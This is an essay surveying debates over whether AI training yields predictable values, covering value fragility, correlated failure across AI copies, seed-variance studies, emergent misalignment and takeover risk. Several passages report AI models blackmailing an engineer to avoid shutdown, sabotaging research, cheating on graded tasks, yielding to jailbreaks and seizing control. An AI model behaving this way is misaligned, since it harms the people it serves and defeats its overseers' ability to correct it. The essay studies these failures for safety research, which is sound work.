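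The best-known argument that a prediction would need great detail is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. If it were powerful enough, it might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. Yudkowsky thinks either mind would create an almost worthless future, although it shares most of what we care about.

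Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without getting bored as people do, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Someone who moves to a new town and wants only the best dinners might try 30 restaurants, pick the best, and eat there every night for the rest of their life. Few people would do this, because we like novelty for its own sake.

One reader of the essay didn't believe that endless repetition of a wonderful experience would be worthless. Whether a single omission ruins everything depends on whether more of one good thing can make up for the lack of another. Suppose people want companionship, novelty and freedom, and an AI divides all the world's resources among them in shares a, b and c. One possible measure of how good the result is for people is

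W = a^0.5 × b^0.3 × c^0.2

The best split is 50%, 30% and 20%. An AI that gets the weights slightly wrong and chooses 40%, 40% and 20% still achieves 97.5% of the best possible score. But if it leaves out freedom, c is zero and so is W, however generously it provides the other two. Another possible measure is

W = 0.5√a + 0.3√b + 0.2√c

By this measure, an AI that leaves out freedom can still achieve about 95% of the best possible score. Yudkowsky claims that human values resemble the first formula in at least a few respects, though he accepts that people could lose some values without losing everything. Research on how values form can't settle which formula is closer to the truth, because that is a judgement about what makes a future worth having.

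Pope's collaborator, apparently Turner, thinks alignment researchers have been wrong to picture human values as one very complicated goal that an AI must copy exactly. In Pope's theory, the complexity comes from bargaining among many fairly simple motives. If one motive gets slightly stronger and another slightly weaker, the bargain changes slightly, as it does when the AI in the first formula gets the weights wrong. Turner gave the example of the person whose reactions to spiders and small fluffy animals are swapped, who could still share a galaxy with the original person.

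The example works partly because each of the two has something to bargain with and both still care what other people want. If the one who likes spiders controlled the whole galaxy and didn't care what anyone else wanted, the one who likes rabbits would get nothing. So it might be safe for an AI to have many tastes that differ from ours, but much less safe for it to disregard ours.

Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued about whether the details matter at all. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions with a formula of about 8,000 parts. One reader pointed out that if the formula were lost, programmers could write another that worked as well, because they would know the aim was to win. Another replied that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster from its point of view. People are more like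 this imagined Deep Blue, since we don't love our friends as a means to some simpler goal.

An AI could still help us get what we want even if engineers didn't write each of our wants into it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement to their book, that engineers might one day give an AI a goal that refers to people and whatever they are trying to do. They think current methods are nowhere near precise enough for this.

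They also don't expect anyone to build an AI that lacks only a taste for novelty. Engineers who could get everything else right could almost certainly also stop the AI before it did harm. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* quotes a recent comment in which Yudkowsky says the book relies little on the 2009 argument, because current technology is too crude for such a near miss.

### A very small amount of concern

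An AI with mostly strange values might still care about people a little. Soares argued in *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free* that even the wish for unfamiliar minds to flourish in their own way is a human value, which an AI won't have unless someone gives it to the AI. Christiano didn't dispute this, but objected to the impression that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for the atoms in their bodies.

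Christiano estimates that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protect the wishes of weaker creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think an AI would very probably give less than a trillionth. People are the only highly intelligent minds whose values we know well, so Christiano finds it odd to be confident that the next kind of mind will care a million times less.

Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that controlled only our solar system would have to give up about that share of its energy to leave us our daylight. If it controlled 100 billion stars like the Sun, the share would be about 1 part in 200 billion billion. Sparing people would therefore take the largest share of the AI's energy at the beginning, when it controls the least. Christiano thinks concern for people at the level of a billionth could be enough to keep them alive,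 but is less sure about a trillionth.

One reply is that people admire kindness because they happen to have it, so the test was chosen to fit the result. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will kill them, whatever else that species values. We would therefore ask this question even if we weren't kind, whereas asking whether the AI will like art would depend on our happening to value art.

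Besides his guess about empathy, Yudkowsky has listed many accidents that made people kind, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours. He and Soares write in *Human Values Are Contingent* that they wouldn't be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they expect less from AI. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list, because having many separate routes to kindness makes it less surprising that a species took some of them. An AI may also have routes of its own, such as learning from people's writing and being rewarded for treating them well.

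Soares accepts that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on people in exactly the right way, those now alive would have a decent chance of a pleasant future. But it could go wrong in many ways, such as by granting every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might permanently hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s. Or it might give all animals almost equal weight and create ideal conditions for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Its small concern for us would also have to coexist with its other preferences. Many people who love nature would remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to change us.

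Someone can care how creatures are treated without caring whether any exist. One participant in the debate said they like chickens and would spend much of their own money to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

Christiano thinks the right kind of concern is more common than Soares suggests. Most people who find that a creature hates their help will try something else or leave it alone, and they don't need a theory of what the creature would want after long reflection to do so. Soares was partly persuaded and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but change them to suit itself. Another participant pointed out that an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of the human taste for power over others. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* added that human minds range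 from Buddha to Stalin, so Christiano's claims are compatible with an AI anywhere in that range.

Christiano's reply is strongest if the AI listens to the people it is helping. This requirement is fairly coarse, since listening can correct many other mistakes. But caring a little about others doesn't always include listening to them, as the example of the person who likes chickens shows. Christiano doesn't think we should rely on luck either, and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

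### What "not killing everyone" requires

Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, that a superintelligence shouldn't kill everyone, is modest. Whether a superintelligence meets it is a yes-or-no question that an observer could answer without first deciding what a good life is.

Some of the futures they warn about would meet this standard, because people who live forever under the morals of the 2020s are still alive, and so are people whom an AI has edited. These examples show how much detail a good future might need, but not how much survival needs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that an AI would keep people alive only if it wanted them to live, because living people are not the most efficient means to most ends. They think even a small protected home for humans, which they call a terrarium, is unlikely.

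That argument assumes an AI that reshapes the world to suit its own values. Carlsmith accepts that such an AI would need values that are almost exactly right, but thinks developers should instead build one that follows instructions and turns down chances to take control. This second kind of AI could have odd motives and still be safe. For example, it might care about "schmonesty", Carlsmith's name for a concept that differs slightly from honesty but agrees with it throughout training. The two concepts may also agree in the situation that matters. People rarely have exactly the same idea of honesty either, but we can often trust them anyway.

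Carlsmith compares this to recognising pictures of cats. A program that mislabels one in a million ordinary pictures has a 99.9% chance of labelling 1,000 of them without a mistake. But if someone searches all possible pictures for the one the program rates as most like a cat, they may well find one it has mislabelled. An AI that uses a concept to rule out bad actions is more like the program labelling ordinary pictures, while an AI that tries to fill the world with whatever best fits the concept is more like the search.

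This tolerance for error has limits. If an AI badly wants to make its owner rich and has a rule against lying, it may look for a way to take control without telling a lie. It is then searching for cases the rule fails to cover. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and thinks limiting what an AI can do would make the problem easier to manage, especially for AIs that aren't yet far more capable than people. But relying on strange motives to restrain a superintelligence still seems extremely dangerous to Carlsmith.

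The modest standard allows a very coarse forecast, such as "this AI will not take control from people". The developer doesn't need to predict what the AI will think of music, for example. But the forecast has to hold in every situation where the AI could take control, including those too dangerous to create as a test.

### One exception in a hundred

Suppose a method of forming minds makes 99% of them care about people in the right way, and the other 1% would do great harm if they could. The 1% is an assumption, but it isn't far from some measured rates of marked psychopathic traits.

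If each of the 1,000 people in a town independently has a 1% chance of turning out badly, about ten will. The chance that more than 20 will is less than 0.2%. The other 990 or so can refuse to work with them, warn each other about them, and lock up those who commit crimes. This makes the town fairly safe, even though it almost certainly contains dangerous people.

Suppose a company trains one AI by a method with the same 1% rate and runs 1,000 copies of it. All the copies have the same values, so there is a 99% chance that none of them is an exception and a 1% chance that they all are. If they all are, there are no well-meaning copies to restrain them.

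If n is the number of minds, p is the chance that any one of them is an exception, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then the variance in the number of exceptions is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average number of exceptions is ten in both towns, but the standard deviation is about 3 for the independent people, where ρ is 0, and about 99 for the copies, where ρ is 1. Someone who knows only the average therefore can't tell which town is safer.

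The next table adds a third case, in which ten companies each train a different AI and run 100 copies of it. This case assumes that each AI turns out well or badly independently of the others.

| Minds | Average number of exceptions | Chance of at least one | Chance that most are exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent people | 10 | 99.996% | Practically zero |
| One AI, 1,000 copies | 10 | 1% | 1% |
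| Ten AIs, 100 copies each | 10 | 9.6% | About 1 in 5 billion |

Spreading power among ten AIs makes it much less likely that most are exceptions, but almost ten times as likely that at least one is. This is safer if the other nine can stop the exception, as they might if it tried to seize a country, but more dangerous if one AI can do irreversible damage by itself, for example by releasing an engineered virus before anyone notices.

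The ten AIs might also go wrong for the same reason. Suppose all ten companies use a technique that has a 0.5% chance of turning every AI trained with it into an exception. The chance that all ten AIs are exceptions is then at least 0.5%, and it would stay at least that high however many more companies used the technique. *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if AIs are this similar, getting the first advanced one right is critical, because later ones will probably share its faults.

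A balance of power helps people only if some of the powerful care about them. If one AI wants to fill the world with paperclips and nine others want staples, pins and so on, they may restrain each other and still leave no room for us. One reader of *Value is Fragile* still thought competition would make a dull universe less likely, because a mind can't relentlessly pursue a single goal unless it has an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

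A 1% failure rate can also mean that an AI with mostly good values behaves badly in 1% of situations. Copies of the same AI then resemble the people in the town, because at any moment most of them are in situations they handle well. Carlsmith suggests that if a few copies went rogue after unusual inputs, developers could use the rest to deal with them. This wouldn't work if the same event, such as a chance to seize power, made every copy fail at once.

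If an exception could kill everyone, a 1% chance of one would be far too high. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. The risk also builds up if developers keep replacing the most powerful AI with a new one. If each of 50 successive AIs had an independent 1% chance of being an exception, the chance that none of them was would be only about 60%. To keep the total risk near 1%, each AI's chance of being an exception would have to be about 0.02%.

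Establishing a rate that low would take many separate cases. If 300 independently trained AIs all turned out well, a researcher could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. To be equally confident that it was below 0.02%, the researcher would need about 15,000 AIs, again with no failures. Testing one AI 15,000 times would teach the researcher a good deal about that AI, but it would still be only one example of what the training method produces. We know roughly how often people turn out not to care about others because there have been billions of people, but nobody has trained thousands of separate superintelligences.

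### Descendants who change

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson supports the objection about changed descendants by dividing all future creatures into a small group, "us", and a much larger and more powerful group, "them". We can't predict what "they" will want, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning we should expect them to kill us and should prevent them from existing. Hanson thinks this reasoning proves too much, because it leads to the same conclusion about our great-grandchildren.

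Some people have replied to Hanson that AI will change faster than humans do, or that human desires are harder to reshape. He answers that culture also changes human values quickly and makes people very pliable. This is true of many specific attitudes. Americans reversed their views on interracial marriage within a lifetime, but they didn't stop loving their children over the same period. Our descendants will probably inherit much the same reward circuitry as we have, unless someone alters it, whereas an AI will not inherit it.

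In another reply, a commenter compared values to a car engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, but that doesn't mean every change to an engine's design will break it. Skilled engineers can improve the design, though random changes would soon ruin it. The commenter thought good values will last only if beings who have them deliberately create others who share them. The comparison explains why some changes are safer than others, but it fits human history poorly, because people have gone on caring about one another even though nobody has designed the way cultures change.

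In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's wider critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort, which is that the usual arguments for the fragility of value also apply between people. If slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when someone powerful pursues them to the limit, then one person's ideal future might be nearly worthless to a neighbour. Carlsmith notes that an AI's mind may differ from ours far more than our neighbours' minds do. Still, anyone who finds the argument convincing for AI has some reason to worry about giving unlimited power to a human.

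Human generations also have a safeguard that doesn't depend on how similar their values are. Children are born a few at a time and grow up while older people are still in charge, and none of them can take over the world when they reach adulthood. In another discussion of AI, one participant was happy to leave the future to the next generation only if that generation couldn't make irreversible changes, such as making its own values permanent.

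Hanson doubts that all our influence over AI must come early, and thinks there might be a long period in which people see how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like. If so, people could correct a bad result, as they usually can with a badly behaved teenager. Whether people get such a period depends on how soon an AI could resist correction, and an AI that could resist from its first day would have to be right from the start.

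## Whether AI training produces the same values each time

Nobody can raise the same child twice, but AI developers can train the same model as often as they can afford to. They can reuse the same data with a new random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the network's initial settings and the order of the training data.

In 2023, Pope argued that once developers have chosen a learning process and a body of data, the resulting mind can't vary much, so similar training on similar data should yield similar minds. Repeated training runs could test this claim. Pope was replying to Yudkowsky, who had pictured possible minds as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope also expected the powerful AIs of the near future to learn mostly from the same human writing, which would make them resemble people as well as each other. Part of his evidence was that networks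 with similar training represent the world in similar ways. But similar representations don't guarantee similar values, since two people can share nearly all their concepts and still want opposite things.

Researchers can measure predictability by training a model repeatedly. If they use the same recipe with different random seeds, the variation in results shows how much depends on chance. They can measure this variation by describing the model's conduct broadly or in detail. They can also test the trained model in situations that its training didn't cover, to see how far a conditional forecast extends. They can record their predictions before each run so that knowing the result doesn't influence them.

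### The same recipe with a different start

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran a kind of twin study on 150 small language models. They started with 25 data recipes, or selections of text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict words. Each recipe came with three pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. They made two safety-trained versions of each of the 75 resulting models, using the same training examples in a different order. They then gave every version 3,212 harmful requests that were disguised to get past the safety training, repeated each request 20 times, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

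| What two models share, besides their design and safety training | Correlation between their failure rates across requests | Chance that a request that nearly always works on one also nearly always works on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.98 | 75% |
| Data recipe only | 0.81 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.78 | 59% |

A fresh pretraining run on the same data changed which requests got through almost as much as a fresh run on different data did. Chang and colleagues also repeated one run twice from its own seed, which kept the initial settings and the order of the data identical. Only tiny variations in how the chips carry out arithmetic could make the two repeats differ, yet models from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of only 0.84. The cloned mollies also differed from one another despite their matching tanks.

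Pope's claim is poorly supported at this level of detail, but better supported for a coarser measure, how often a model fails to refuse. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models in this rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. A forecaster who knew exactly what each recipe does on average would therefore predict the rate with an R² of 0.49. This estimate is rough, since the recipe's true share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. It is also local in Lewontin's sense, because 25 recipes that were more alike would have explained less of the variance.

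The 0.98 in the table is not comparable with the correlation of 0.45 between human twins' benevolence scores, because they measure different things. The human figure measures whether twins resemble each other on one value across many pairs, while the model figure measures whether two models fail on the same requests. Any two models will agree to some extent, because some requests are harder to refuse than others. A fairer comparison uses the overall failure rate. Two models that share a recipe but not a pretraining run are the closest match to identical twins who grew up together, and the split of the variance implies a correlation of 0.49 between their failure rates. This is close to the 0.45 for human twins, which may be a coincidence, but it suggests that training can leave as much to chance as a human childhood does.

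These models have at most a billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading models, and larger ones might vary less. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared how models from different seeds predict the next word. Their predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Chang and colleagues saw no such clear trend in refusals. The correlation between models that shared only their data was 0.78, 0.77 and 0.81 at three increasing sizes.

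*PolyPythias* (2025) reports 45 new pretraining runs of even smaller models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Training followed a very consistent course in all but a few outlier runs. So Pope may be right that seeds have little effect on what a model learns to do, even if they greatly affect where its safety training fails.

### Opinions that depend on the order of the answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a model's values than its resistance to trick requests. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, they used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States choose different answers. They trained three language models on mixtures of the two parties' answers, then asked the same questions in different words. The models overrepresented whichever party's answers were more common in training. For example,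 when 60% of the training answers were the Democrats', one model gave the Democrats' answer 72% of the time.

Liu and colleagues repeated this training with three seeds and found the same pattern each time. The typical standard deviation across seeds was 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the training method. Every repeat started from the same pretrained model, so this small spread doesn't include differences between pretraining runs, which mattered more than the seed used in later training in the study of refusals.

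When the researchers listed the possible answers in reverse order, the effect of the training usually reversed too, so that training on more Democratic examples made a model side with the Republicans. The models seem to have learned partly to prefer certain option numbers. Someone who looked only at the three seeds would have concluded that the training reliably produces a political outlook, when part of what it reliably produced was a preference for, say, option 1. Questionnaires can mislead researchers about people too, but reversing the order of the options doesn't change which party a person supports.

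In other studies with three seeds, the direction of an effect was easier to repeat than its size. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training meant to change the style of a model's answers also seemed to make them more stereotyped. The increases were 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, and only the largest was clearly different from zero. In *C-VARC* (2025), a method for teaching models Chinese moral rules beat a simpler one with every seed. Across seeds, one model's scores on a moral test ranged from 85.6 to 86.7, and another's from 64.3 to 68.9.

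Three runs are too few to measure a spread well. If results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one researchers calculate from three runs. Rare exceptions are even harder to find. If one run in 100 produced a model with dangerously different values, three runs would miss it 97% of the time, and even 75 pretraining runs would miss it 47% of the time.

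### The same training in a new situation

Developers also need to know whether what a model learns in training will apply in other situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training such behavior out of Anthropic's Claude models.

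They first generated thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. The average rate of misconduct across three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this material lowered it to about 1%.

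They then tried training on material in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. On the original test, this did as well as the best of the test-like training, with about 1/28 as much text. The improvement also carried over better to a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. Training on cases like the test had not reduced misconduct on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the two methods were about equally good.

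The effect also depended on a revision step that few people would think to include in a forecast. After writing the advice, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The conditional prediction "a model that learns from good ethical advice will behave well" is therefore too vague to be useful, because it applies to both cases.

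As they expected, training on documents about the constitution helped. In one experiment, such documents together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But they were surprised by how little the test-like transcripts helped and how much the advice did. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings.

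Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was less encouraging: Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. "Often" is a judgement, not a measured rate, but it comes from a team that investigates why Claude misbehaves. The two accounts are compatible, since some training can carry over widely even if most does not. Lindsey adds that developers increasingly need to look inside models to anticipate, among other things, how training will shape a model's alignment. They would need this less if they could tell from the training material which lessons will carry over.

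A test can also differ from real use in ways that affect the result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one might expect the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice, so the tests helped to rank models even though the measured rates were inaccurate.

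### Insecure code and bird names

The effects of training sometimes spread much further than anyone intends. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model began to behave badly in general, suggesting that a bored user try expired medicines and choosing Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a later experiment, a model trained on nineteenth-century names for birds started to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

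Researchers already knew that further training could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, but those who found that training on insecure code could make a model praise Hitler were surprised. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of it beforehand. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and can now produce it deliberately. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sports, which gave misaligned answers to questions outside those subjects 27%, 35% and 27% of the time.

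Past cases thus let researchers correctly predict, in broad terms, that narrow training in bad conduct can spread. Forecasting how far it will spread is harder. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the rate of misconduct can drop sharply when researchers change the format but not the content of the training examples, for instance from requests for advice to coding tasks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect very sensitive to minor properties of the data, and none of the internal signals it tracked consistently predicted when misconduct would begin.

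*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) had more success. Its researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow training, and could predict from the recordings how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after that training. A similar study in humans would measure infants' reactions to toys and use them to predict their values 20 years later.

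A model that learns to cheat in training doesn't always behave worse elsewhere. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them impossible to complete without cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model learned to hack and cheat on graded tasks, but was no worse than an ordinary Claude when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape. It did these things only when the researchers told it they were grading it and made the grader clearly visible.

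A forecaster who relied on the insecure-code experiment would have got this wrong. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model that sees an acceptable reason for cheating may not come to think of itself as a villain, since a model in the earlier work could write insecure code without turning bad if the user said it was for a cybersecurity class. This explanation came after both results, but researchers could test it. They could record how far they expect misconduct to spread with and without an innocent reason for cheating, then train several copies of a model on the same cheating tasks and give half of them that reason.

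Yudkowsky was among those who thought the insecure-code result might be good news, because if a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general. This might work because the model has already learned a concept of goodness from human writing. A later OpenAI experiment is consistent with this idea. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and fairness into a model's usual training. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and training on health questions alone also reduced cheating and deception elsewhere. But a model whose character is this easy to improve may also be easy to corrupt.

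### From present models to stronger ones

These experiments are better evidence about AI than any study of twins or orphanages, because the learners are AI models and the trainers chose a target beforehand. They support Pope's view that people can study how a learner's experience shapes its behavior and use what they find. But the regularities depend on certain conditions, including current training methods and levels of ability. The two sides dispute whether the regularities will hold for systems much more capable than people.

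Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a disagreement among researchers about this step. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thinks present methods will be enough. He argues that models have improved smoothly, so developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also thinks that safeguards can evolve along with the models. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time for this. The Claude experiments can't settle this disagreement, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

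Testing whether training produces the same values each time is hard because repeating it takes so much computing. Chang and colleagues mention ten pretraining runs of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each run took about 15,000 hours of computing on one chip, or 20 months. The leading models need far more, so a developer will usually see only one result from each training recipe.

Smaller models could still provide evidence that should change some minds. For example, researchers could train 50 models, each from its own pretraining run, so that a drive to help people and a drive to win their approval earn exactly the same score. They would then test the models in situations where helping someone makes that person angry. If half of the models helped and half flattered, and nobody could predict from the training records which would do which, then rewards and experiences would determine values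 much less than Pope thinks. If all 50 flattered, the outcome would be repeatable, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that training tends to produce stand-ins for what developers want.

Researchers could also test whether an upbringing makes a model's values more dependable. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting a model's training text as the experiences of a single character, who might learn about forestry and stewardship from a kind grandfather, so that the model absorbs values from the start. Aydin and colleagues haven't tried this. For a fair test, researchers would train ten models this way and ten in the usual way on the same facts, then give all 20 the same narrow training in bad conduct. If the models trained on the character's experiences changed less and differed less from one another, a humanlike upbringing would have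 worked on a learner without a human brain, which Yudkowsky has long doubted is possible.

To persuade Yudkowsky and Soares further, forecasts would have to stay accurate as models became much more capable. Before each new generation of models, forecasters who knew the training plan and the earlier results would publish how often they expected the new models to deceive people, resist correction or seize an advantage. Another team would keep the test situations secret and include some in which the model had good reason to believe that nobody would ever find out what it did. If the forecasts stayed accurate over several generations, as the models went from weaker than their testers to clearly stronger, it would be hard to maintain that engineers can't foresee what training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that none of the tests gave a model a real chance to take over the world.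 They would then need a reason to expect the forecasts to fail at that point after staying accurate through every earlier increase in power.
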